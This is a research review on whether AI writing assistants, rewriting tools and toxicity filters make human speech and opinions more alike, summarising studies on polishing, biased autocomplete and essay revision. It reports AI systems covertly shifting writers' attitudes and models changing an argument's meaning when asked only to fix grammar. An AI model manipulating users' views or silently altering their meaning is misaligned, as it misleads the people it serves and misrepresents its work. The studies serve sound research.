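# Does AI make human speech more alike? Evidence from writing assistants, rewriting tools and automated moderation

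## How AI comes between a writer and a reader, and what can be lost

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which a computer program alters, adds to or writes a message for one of them. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, that program has often been a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can write, continue, edit or judge it. Researchers study whether such programs make people's writing and opinions more alike than they would otherwise be, an effect they call homogenization. A related question is whether software can make online argument less hostile without also removing dialect, dissent and plain disagreement.

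In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) took messages people had written unaided and asked several LLMs to polish them before sending. One commenter had written "some drunk moron will start another one soon". Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, changed this to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs".

The polished version removes the contempt, which is presumably what someone who asks for polish wants. It keeps the prediction but replaces "soon" with something vaguer. The commenter also blamed somebody and gave drink as the cause, and the polished version leaves out both. A polite version could have kept them, as in "Someone who has been drinking will start another one soon."

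This commenter wrote casually but not in dialect, so they had less to lose than some other writers. In African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, "they be raising the rent" means that the landlords do it regularly. A tool that changes this to "they are raising the rent" removes the meaning that it happens regularly.

### Four points at which a system can act

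A system can act while the writer is still typing, as when autocomplete in an email program or phone keyboard offers the next few words. The writer can accept them or keep typing. Accepted words are the writer's choice only in the sense that the writer didn't reject them, and the company chose the model and often switched the feature on. The reader can rarely tell whether words were suggested. Chen and Chen cite experiments in which people judged a conversation partner more harshly if they suspected the partner of using suggested replies, and others in which most recipients of a personal message never considered that a machine might have written it until someone told them.

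Rewriting comes later, when the text is finished. The writer usually asks for the change, so it looks like the writer's own choice, but the writer may not check the result closely. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 UK adults write paragraphs on political questions. Each writer then received an AI paragraph based on their own rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and was asked to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed the AI text only 23% of the time, and they preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Platforms can also encourage people to use these tools. LinkedIn built an AI writing assistant into its post button and has since removed it, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*.

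A platform or its volunteer moderators usually decide what to filter, and the writer finds out afterwards, if at all. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, list the usual forms: prompts to reconsider before posting, removal, warning labels, and algorithms that hide comments users have flagged or voted down. Sometimes the law requires platforms to remove content. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 obliged them to take down clearly illegal content, and *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how platforms under that kind of pressure turned to automated systems. Readers can see a warning label, but they can't see a comment that never appeared, and a removed comment leaves at most a placeholder.

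Ranking changes how many people see a post without changing its words. The platform decides the order of the feed, and readers see only authentic posts, but they cannot know which posts were ranked below the point where they stopped scrolling. The writer may not know either, so demotion is harder to contest than a bad rewrite, which the writer can at least read and discard.

A discourse-cleaning system is any system that rewrites, removes, hides or demotes speech to make a conversation less hostile. Writers choose to use some of these systems, while others act without consulting the writer, and the objections to the two kinds differ.

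### Three effects that go by the name of homogenization

Suppose four people have positions on rent control between 0 (firmly against) and 100 (firmly for). Each writes a paragraph with AI help, and readers estimate the writer's position from the paragraph. The three rows below the first show invented outcomes. The standard deviation measures how far the scores typically lie from their mean.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Mean | Standard deviation |
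|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 | 22.4 |
| Moved | 35 | 55 | 75 | 95 | 65 | 22.4 |
| Squeezed | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 50 | 11.2 |
| Scrambled | 60 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 50 | 22.4 |

When the tool moves everyone up by 15 points, the four disagree as much as before, but a reader would now count three supporters of rent control instead of two. This is a directional shift, in which many texts move towards the same side, whether or not their spread changes.

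Squeezing has the opposite effects. It leaves the average at 50 and two people on each side, but it removes the strong views and so reduces viewpoint diversity, the spread of stances and reasons in a body of speech. A reader who knows that the tool halves every distance from 50 can still recover all four positions by doubling the distances.

An ordinary reader can't correct the scrambled scores this way. Their mean and spread match the originals, so a study that measured only those would find no effect. But the correlation between what people think and what readers take them to think is zero, so the paragraphs no longer carry information about the speaker. No real tool shuffles opinions this neatly. The example shows only that such a loss may not appear in the usual statistics.

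Real tools tend to both shift the average and reduce the variation around it. Röttger and colleagues asked a separate group of readers how confident each writer seemed. With AI help, the average rating rose by 7.8 points on a 100-point scale, and the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5. Both changes occurred because writers who seemed unconfident gained about 18 points, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of rewritten personal narratives, reports that three commercial models moved features of style in a common direction, and that Claude Sonnet also reduced the variance of 45 of the 58 features measured.

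Röttger and colleagues also found that AI help made writers seem more extreme in their political opinions, by 4.5 points. The direction of this shift depends on the scale used. On a scale of extremity, writers move up together. On a scale that runs from against to for, opponents move down and supporters move up, so they end further apart. The same data set can therefore show AI making opinions more alike on one measure and more extreme on another.

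The loss of information about the speaker has to be tested separately. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) trains a program to recognise authors from their unaided messages, then checks how often it still identifies the right author after an AI has rewritten them. It calls the drop in accuracy the Idiolect Erasure Rate, an idiolect being one person's way of using language. If the program identified the right author 80% of the time before rewriting and 50% after, the rate would be 30 points. Chen and Chen apply similar reasoning to mood and manner, but also retrain the program on polished text. If it can then recover information it had missed, the polishing only changed the form of that information; if it still can't, the information has probably gone. They also point out that less variation can be a gain, as when an editor makes a writer easier to read by removing meaningless clutter.

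### How researchers turn text into numbers

Nobody can read millions of posts, so most of this research relies on automatic measurement. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text, like coordinates on a map, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Researchers can then measure how tightly a set of essays clusters, or which way an essay moves when someone revises it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) uses embeddings and finds that people's own revisions move essays slightly and in varied directions, while LLM revisions move them further and in a common direction. But closeness doesn't show that two essays agree. Essays for and against rent control may be close just because they share a subject and most of their vocabulary.

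A classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories. People label a few thousand examples, say as spam or not spam, and the program learns which patterns of words go with which label. It then gives each new text a score, and whoever uses the program chooses the score above which a text counts as spam. Programs that detect AI writing mostly work like this.

A toxicity score comes from the same kind of classifier and estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude or abusive. The best-known scorer is the Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. News sites used it to moderate comments, and AI developers used it to clean training data and to grade the models trained on that data. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave the discussion.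 Hartmann and colleagues found that the people who labelled the examples had looser instructions, which let them label a comment toxic for rudeness alone.

Perspective gives each comment a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the comment is to be toxic. A comment at 0.9 is therefore not necessarily nastier than one at 0.6. The service receives only the text, with no information about who is speaking to whom, which makes errors more likely with dialect, reclaimed slurs and people who quote abuse in order to object to it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on 31 December 2026, so researchers will no longer be able to rerun the many studies that relied on it.

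### Hostility, incivility, intolerance and dissent

A toxicity score combines hostility, incivility, intolerance and dissent, which a fair moderator would want to keep separate. Hostility is attack or contempt directed at a person or group, as human readers judge it. Incivility is a rude tone, such as swearing or name-calling. Rossini's *Beyond Incivility* proposes a test for it: if a comment is merely uncivil, removing the offending word makes it civil without changing its substance. Intolerance is in the substance of a comment that attacks people for what they are or denies them rights, so rewording doesn't remove it. Dissent is speech that opposes a majority, an authority or the prevailing view, whether politely or not.

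Rossini's example of polite intolerance is the claim that people on welfare should not have the vote. It contains no rude words, so a filter for tone has nothing to flag. Foote and colleagues print a sample of Reddit comments that an algorithm had flagged as toxic, which includes the reverse case of rudeness without intolerance. "How stupid are these politicians!!" scored 0.83. It is uncivil, and contemptuous enough to count as hostile, but it is a citizen's complaint about people in power and threatens nobody's rights. Another comment, 'I taught mine "fuck off" and they do, indeed, fuck off', scored 0.91 and seems to be a joke about somebody's pet.

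Such cases are not rare. Rossini's coders read 12,330 comments on Brazilian political news from 2015, on Facebook and on news sites. They classed 37.8% as uncivil and 7.8% as intolerant. Only 10.8% of the uncivil comments were also intolerant, and 48% of the intolerant ones were civil. Out of every thousand comments, a filter that caught every uncivil comment and nothing else would remove 378, of which about 337 would not be intolerant. It would leave up about 37 of the 78 intolerant comments because they were civil.

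Incivility in the comments was also more common where people disagreed, and about 61% more likely where commenters gave reasons for their opinions. This correlation comes from one country in a year of political crisis, and the figures will differ elsewhere. But it gives a reason to expect that a filter for tone will remove arguments too. Rossini also objects that people in power have long called protest movements uncivil to avoid answering them.

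A similar caution applies to reducing polarization. Affective polarization is dislike of political opponents as people, rather than disagreement with their policies. Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, treat dislike and disagreement as separate outcomes. A system that reduces dislike while people continue to disagree has a quite different effect from one that gets them to agree. Hruschka and Appel also note that polarization can rise because a marginalised group has started to press for equal power, in which case reducing it is not obviously progress.

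### How much text AI now writes or edits

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for their AI detectors' errors. The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It is highest on small sites that few others link to (27.5%) and lowest on the most linked-to domains (11.6%).

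The Pew Research Center's figure is much lower. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, using the same archive and one of the same detectors. Pew counted the pages that the detector flagged and did not adjust for its mistakes, which may explain part of the gap. The restriction to English does not explain it, since Visokay and colleagues find more AI text in English than in other languages. Old pages lower both averages. Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT, the Pew share is over a third.

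Many web pages belong to businesses such as shops and hair salons, so social media offers better evidence of how people talk to one another. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) tracked three social media sites until October 2024. Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector, has published newer figures, based on about a million posts that users of its browser extension came across. The table combines the 2024 study's figures with Pangram's shares of fully AI-generated posts for April to June 2026, as given in The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*.

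| Site | October 2024 | 2026, posts of 50–250 words | 2026, longer posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | no figure | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 37% | 28% | 31% |
| Quora | 39% | no figure | no figure |
| X | no figure | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 2.45% | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | no figure | 12% | 10% |

The detectors and samples differ, so the apparent fall at Medium may not be real. Pangram's chief executive told 404 Media that the 2026 figures are probably a lower bound, because people who install an AI detector tend to avoid AI writing.

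The standard figures for writing outside social media are older. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 18% of US consumer finance complaints were AI-assisted in August 2024, as were about 24% of press releases on one large service a month later. Growth had flattened by then, though they acknowledged that newer models might have become harder to detect. Visokay and colleagues find an acceleration since 2025, which makes a general ceiling look unlikely.

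Writers also have a reason to keep using AI. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored nearly a million LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 for AI involvement and compared posts by the same author. Each 0.1 increase in the score was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments, mainly because the AI-assisted posts were longer and had fewer links. The heaviest AI users wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for the lightest users. The data don't show whether using AI led them to avoid the subject or whether people who avoid politics are more inclined to use AI.

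All these numbers measure text that a model wrote or noticeably edited. They will rarely include an email whose writer accepted three suggested words, a comment that a filter removed, or a post that a ranking system showed to few people.

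## Autocomplete that takes a side: experiments on writers' opinions

AI suggestions may change a writer's opinion even when they are too slight to show up in counts of AI text. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that later work builds on, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. It ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, and hidden instructions steered its suggestions towards praise of social media for about half of these people and towards criticism for the others.

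People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Attitudes shifted less than writing did, with a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations compared with about 0.5. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Judging opinions by the posts alone would therefore have overestimated how much they changed.

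The experiment covered a single topic. The team waited until the end to ask participants to recall what they had thought before writing, because asking for opinions beforehand might have made people feel committed to their first answer. The assistant affected even these recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation.

### Five more topics, with attitudes measured weeks before

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed both weaknesses in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total, publicly committing to their hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

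In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in education (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). One group had no help. Another had autocomplete from GPT-3.5, which was instructed to favour testing and offered phrases of about 24 words that the writer could accept by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote unaided. Everyone then answered a survey that hid the question about testing among questions on unrelated topics.

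People who had used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group on a five-point scale. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes the scale as running from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 for "not sure". The average would shift by half a point if half the people moved one step towards the AI's side.

The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the autocomplete. Both groups could read the case for testing, so new information can't be the whole explanation. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the effect comes from people working the assistant's views into their own writing. But the comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because people saw the list only once, before they started, while the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote. Chatbots show a similar gap without any co-writing. In *The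 Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI.

In the second experiment, 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant ran on GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant completed the sentence with a claim that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

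This time the team had measured everyone's attitudes weeks earlier, so they didn't have to rely on memory. People with the assistant moved towards its side, and the control group did not move. In the terms used for the rent control example, this is a directional shift. The spread of opinion also shrinks if the people furthest from the assistant's position move the most, but an average can't show whether they do.

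About 30% of the people with autocomplete in the first experiment accepted none of its text. Dolan and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* both report that these people's attitudes shifted too. Williams-Ceci's remark to Dolan is slightly weaker. She said that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which could describe the average for the whole group. Because participants chose whether to accept suggestions, those who refused them all may also have differed from the control group beforehand. If the finding holds, though, writers can't avoid the influence just by rejecting the suggestions.

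Few participants seem to have noticed any of this. Roughly three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Jakesch and colleagues had used the same phrase in 2023. In that experiment, 10% of the people who shared the assistant's opinion noticed an imbalance, compared with 30% of those who didn't. The phrase combines two judgments, so participants who found the arguments sensible but one-sided might still have agreed with it. Dolan describes more telling answers to a second question, in which most participants denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

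### Warnings before and after

In the second experiment, the team warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the warnings. Suppose a warning removed 28% of a half-point shift, or 0.14 points, and people's answers typically vary by about a point. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would then require roughly 800 people in each group. Accounting for their earlier attitudes lowers that number, perhaps by half. But dividing 1,097 people equally among a control group, an unwarned group and two warned groups puts only about 270 in each. It is safer to conclude only that the warnings didn't remove the whole effect.

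A warning did weaken the persuasion in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). In the experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with GPT-4.1 in a chat window. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party, in a message that also tied OpenAI's chief executive to the other side.

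The warning's wording seems to matter. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a general caution that AI systems may be biased protected people significantly less than warnings that named a hostile party. Science News likens the autocomplete warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which is closer to the general caution. The setting may matter too. People who had read the strongest partisan warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued with it more. With autocomplete, writers have no opponent to argue with, and the text they would have to resist is already in their own essay.

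General notices also do little to change how people treat finished AI text. Röttger and colleagues repeated their paragraph-writing task with 669 new writers and showed some of them a pop-up notice both before they edited the AI's version and before they chose between it and their own. One of the notices was a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The notices had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. The experiment tested what people will put their name to, not what they believe, but the result makes fixes that depend on writers' vigilance look less promising.

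### One writing session, step by step

For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people straight after they had written about social media with a biased assistant, to learn how its suggestions might influence their opinions. The interviewer played back a recording of each session, pausing when a suggestion appeared to ask what the writer had been thinking. The researchers quote one participant, P7, at every stage, and together the quotations give roughly the following account.

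P7 wanted to write that social media helps people with particular interests, using hobbies and philosophical debates as examples. The system showed suggestions after a pause of about two seconds. After P7 started typing, it showed one that broadly matched P7's idea but was more general. P7 now had a finished sentence to judge before having worked out the argument.

The suggestions "weren't things that I would have written myself specifically", but P7 accepted some of them because they didn't contradict anything P7 planned to say. One read "overall, social media is good for society". P7 wasn't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms and deleted "overall". The deletion was a real correction, but it left in place the assistant's claim that social media is good for society.

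P7 then felt that the accepted sentences were too generic and needed support, so P7 set out to use a personal experience to explain how social media connects people around the world, a point that had come from the assistant. P7 turned down another suggestion, which was "fine", to word the idea differently. When the interviewer asked whether the AI had influenced the essay, P7 thought it had not, citing the rejected suggestions.

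Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing, in which the writer gets ideas by judging and elaborating on the assistant's suggestions instead of first searching memory for something to say. The suggestions matched P7's existing view, so they changed the argument but not the conclusion. Other participants moved further. P15 had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted the assistant's critical points about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". P1 noticed in the interview that the suggestions had drawn attention to the drawbacks and away from the advantages.

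None of these people accepted a statement they thought false. The bias lay in which true or plausible points the assistant suggested, and a writer who checks suggestions one at a time can't notice the ones that never appear. This may be why so many people in the experiments found a one-sided assistant balanced, and why a warning to be careful didn't help them much, since they were already being careful about each sentence.

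Three participants, including P5 and P6, experienced the assistant mainly as an intrusion. P6, a trained writer, tried to type fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing. P5 found a favourable assistant annoying and noticed how positive it was. P1, however, came to trust the assistant so much that, after about four sentences, P1 saw no need to read a suggestion to the end before accepting it.

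### The suggestions' effect on words people typed themselves

Bhat and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds, while pauses long enough to trigger a suggestion added up to 72 seconds in the control group. The difference of nearly 40 seconds, in a session of about four minutes, is a cautious estimate of the time people spent judging suggestions.

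The researchers sorted both suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and contact with friends. For each suggestion on a topic, a participant's essay contained about 4.4 more words on that topic. Some of those words came from accepted suggestions. When the researchers excluded all accepted text, they still found about 1.95 extra words per suggestion, which the participants had typed themselves.

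The estimated odds that an essay would touch on a topic were also 3.97 times as high when there were one or more suggestions about it, or 1.65 times as high counting only text the writers typed themselves. For a topic that would otherwise have a 20% chance of appearing, the chance would rise to about 50% and 29% respectively.

The interviews show that suggestions also prompted sentences that participants typed themselves, which is why an effect remains when accepted text is excluded. P7 typed a story about connecting with people, and P5 and P12 typed rebuttals to suggestions they disliked.

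Part of the correlation may arise because autocomplete continues what the writer has just written. Someone who cares about loneliness will write about it, get suggestions about it and then write more about it, so the logs would look much the same even if the suggestions had no influence. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is not strictly causal. Comparing the groups avoids this problem because the assistants were assigned at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more than the control group about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. But that comparison includes suggested text that participants accepted, so the case for an influence on the words they typed themselves rests on the correlation and the interviews together.

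Both groups with an assistant also covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone, judging by a map the researchers made from embeddings of the sentences. The two assistants steered writers in opposite directions, so the two groups combined may have covered as wide a range as the control group, whereas a popular product would steer all its users in the same direction.

None of this yet explains why attitudes should change. Bhat and colleagues point to self-persuasion, the finding that arguments people produce or develop themselves sway them more than arguments they hear from others, especially if they feel in control. P7, who backed the assistant's claim with a personal experience and felt free throughout, fits the description well. Williams-Ceci mentions three ways in which it could work:

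- People may adjust their attitude to remove an uncomfortable conflict with what they have written (cognitive dissonance).
- They may have had no firm view, and infer one from their own essay (self-perception).
- The assistant's arguments may just be the easiest to remember when the survey arrives (biased scanning).

She told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to distinguish among the explanations. If people who accepted none of the suggested text still shifted their opinions, the first two explanations can still apply, provided that the suggestions influenced the sentences they typed themselves. Biased scanning requires only that they read the suggestions. It also implies a short-lived effect, because it depends on what is fresh in memory.

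P5 and P12 argued against the assistant's position, so self-persuasion should have pushed them further away from it. A better test would check whether this happens in an experiment large enough to include many such writers. If they moved towards the assistant's position anyway, mere exposure would be the more likely cause.

### How far the result carries over to ordinary autocomplete

The assistants in these experiments favored one side because the researchers designed them to. In the 2023 study, GPT-3's suggestions at first followed the participant's view when the participant argued strongly for the other side, so the team added a second hidden instruction just before the latest sentence. Human raters then found that 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended view. Ordinary autocomplete has no such instruction and will often continue the opinion already on the page.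 It may still lean one way even when told to stay faithful to the writer, and models asked for whole essays often produce neutral ones, but such a lean differs from a hidden instruction to argue one side.

Jakesch and colleagues reply that they chose a strong bias to test what such a system could do, and agree that most deployed models will be less definite. They add that their design understates the risk, because participants used the assistant only once, while real users return to theirs regularly and millions of them share the same model. In a statement quoted by Scientific American, Naaman, who took part in all three studies, called bias "explicitly built into AI interactions" very plausible. He told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election. He is right about how few votes can decide a close election, but he assumes that a shift on a survey scale lasts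 until polling day and changes a vote.

The models tested, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also far behind what people use now, and it is hard to say whether newer ones would have a stronger or weaker effect. Several of Bhat's interviewees accepted suggestions because the prose was so good, and P1 took the vocabulary as a sign of expertise, so the better writing of newer models could strengthen the effect. Newer models may also be better at working out what the writer wants to say, which would weaken it.

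Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reported that the original team had repeated the social media experiment on another topic and got the same result. The 2026 experiments add five topics and a better measure of change. But Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman co-wrote all three studies described here, and the interview study reuses the 2023 logs, so the studies' agreement is weaker evidence than the same result from an unconnected team would be.

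*When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) found a weaker influence in a different task. In the study, 414 people wrote short stories, some with single-word suggestions like those on a phone keyboard. For some stories, the model always suggested words that went against gender stereotypes, such as "she" for a doctor. In some scenarios, this led people to write more stories that broke the stereotype. But people overrode these suggestions much more often than stereotypical ones, and stories that broke the stereotype did not outnumber those that kept to it in any scenario. The study measured stories, not attitudes, and stereotypes are probably harder to shift than a view on standardized testing. The length of the suggestions may also matter. The experiments on attitudes offered whole phrases or sentences, and Baumler and Daumé cite earlier work in which longer suggestions had more influence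 on the opinions people expressed.

Participants might also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. When Jakesch and colleagues asked people to guess the purpose of the study, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. This result and the decoy questions in the later experiments make a demand effect unlikely. It is harder to rule out that participants wanted to be consistent with what they had written. Someone who has just written that fracking should be banned may choose the matching answer a few minutes later to avoid contradicting the essay, without having changed their mind much.

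A survey some weeks later would help to separate the two, but these experiments measured attitudes only in the short term. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their participants' attitudes was probably transient. The closest long-term figures come from studies of chatbots that openly try to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an effect of 12.9 percentage points had shrunk to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

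If opin shifts caused by autocomplete faded at the same rate, a half-point shift would shrink to about a fifth of a point after a month and less than a tenth by the later date. The shifts might last longer, because people have put the arguments into their own words, or fade sooner, because nobody set out to convince them. An assistant built into an email program would also influence its users again every day. A single-session experiment can't show whether many small shifts would add up or level off.

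## Asking a model to write or revise an essay: what happens to the argument

Instead of using autocomplete, many people ask a chatbot to write a whole draft or improve a finished text. The model determines the order of the points, the evidence and often the conclusion, and the writer sees the result all at once. Abdulhai, White and colleagues studied both uses in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*.

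### One hundred essays on money and happiness

The team asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" It randomly assigned 55 of them a chat window with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to use however they liked. The other 45 had to write without AI.

Twelve of the people with the chatbot refused to let it write any of their essay. Another 16, the light users, took less than 40% of their text from it, by their own estimate, which the team checked against the chat logs. One light user asked how money leads to happiness and built an essay on the points in the reply. Another pasted in a full draft, got a list of comments, and pasted in the same draft again unchanged. The remaining 27 were heavy users.

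GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, then classified each essay as arguing for, arguing against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the control essays had been neutral, the share among heavy users would be about 68%, or roughly 18 people out of 27 instead of 11.

Heavy users also rated their own essays as less creative, and much less in their own voice, than the control group rated theirs. Yet they were about as satisfied with the result and reported struggling just as much to write it. Light users gave much the same answers as people who had no chatbot.

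The published chat logs show how a neutral essay can come about. Two users asked for balance, but only after the model had laid out several sides. One, a heavy user, asked for ideas and received ten possible angles. The user then requested an introduction with the thesis that money covers basic needs but can't bring happiness by itself, and requested the rest a paragraph at a time. The other asked whether money leads to happiness and got one answer from a "subjective" perspective and one from an "objective" perspective, then requested a paragraph of each kind and a third combining them.

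Both finished essays also cite the same 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton and its income threshold of $75,000 a year. In the published essays from the control group, one writer quotes the actor Jim Carrey and another mentions celebrity breakdowns and divorces. In the wider sample, too, heavy users' essays relied more on statistics and expert opinion, and they contained about half as many pronouns.

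Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the AI-written essays fail to convey what the users thought. The experiment can't show this, because the questionnaire beforehand covered AI and writing habits but not money. Participants were randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but they chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm view on money may be more likely to let the chatbot write the essay, and might have written a balanced one without it.

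Random assignment allows a rough check on this explanation, because the 55 people with the chatbot should have held about the same mix of opinions as the 45 without it. If the heavy users were simply the undecided ones, the light users would be more likely to have firm views, and their essays should differ from the control group's. On the team's map of embeddings, the light users' essays overlap with the control group's. This is weak evidence that self-selection isn't the whole explanation, since embeddings are poor at detecting which side an essay takes and the groups are small. Comparing all 55 people with all 45 would have been a fairer test, although the light users would have diluted any effect.

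The result also relies on another LLM to judge the essays' stance, and on a single question to which "it depends" is a sensible answer. I would treat the rise in neutral essays as a plausible hypothesis.

The loss of voice is better supported, because the gap was too large to attribute to chance, but it is unsurprising that a chatbot's text doesn't sound like the person who requested it. *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, a related paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports the same loss of voice and creativity among 50 users. Some of these users may also be among the 100, so the paper doesn't count as independent confirmation.

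### Student essays that three models revised

Writers in the second study did not choose how much AI to use. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote short opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars, then revised them after an expert commented on each draft. Abdulhai and colleagues later gave the same drafts and comments to three small models: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku. The students' second drafts show how they used the same comments without the models.

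Each model worked under five different instructions: revise the essay, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, or expand on its ideas. The label "minimal edits" is misleading because the prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." A model that replaced most of the wording was still following that prompt, so these results are weak evidence about light editing.

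To measure how much of the wording changed, the team used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. The calculation turns the word counts of each version into shares, averages the two lists of shares, and measures how far each version lies from that average. With P and Q for the two lists and M for their average, the formula is:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where D(P‖M) = Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)], summed over every word w.

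The JSD is 0 if both versions use the same words in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no words in common. Suppose an editor replaces a quarter of the words in an essay with words that appear nowhere in the original. The unchanged words add nothing to the sum. Each removed or added word appears in only one version, so its share of that version is twice its share of the average. Since log₂ 2 is 1, these words add their share of the text to the sum, which gives a JSD of 0.25.

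The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Under the general instruction to revise, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476, and GPT-5 mini scored nearly three times as high as the students, with many essays above 0.7. The exact values depend on details such as the base of the logarithm, so the gap between students and models matters more.

JSD ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" count as identical. It also rises when an editor adds new material but keeps every original sentence. A high score therefore shows a change in vocabulary, but not necessarily in opinion.

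In general revisions, the models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%, while the students typically changed either by less than 5%. The team interprets this as a shift from personal experience towards impersonal, academic prose.

Some edits changed the argument itself. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is close to the opposite. It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, so the sentence no longer makes sense, and it deleted "perhaps". Another student concluded that self-driving cars would be more of a hindrance than a help. GPT-5 mini, also asked to correct the grammar, added "in the near term" and a recommendation to continue testing the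 cars.

For these grammar edits, the models also had the expert's comments, which dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. Without the comments, grammar edits moved the essays only about a third as far in embedding space (0.013 instead of 0.042 for GPT-5 mini, and 0.012 instead of 0.033 for Gemini). Röttger and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models alter meaning even when told to make only grammatical corrections. That claim is too strong for someone who pastes in an essay and asks only for a grammar check.

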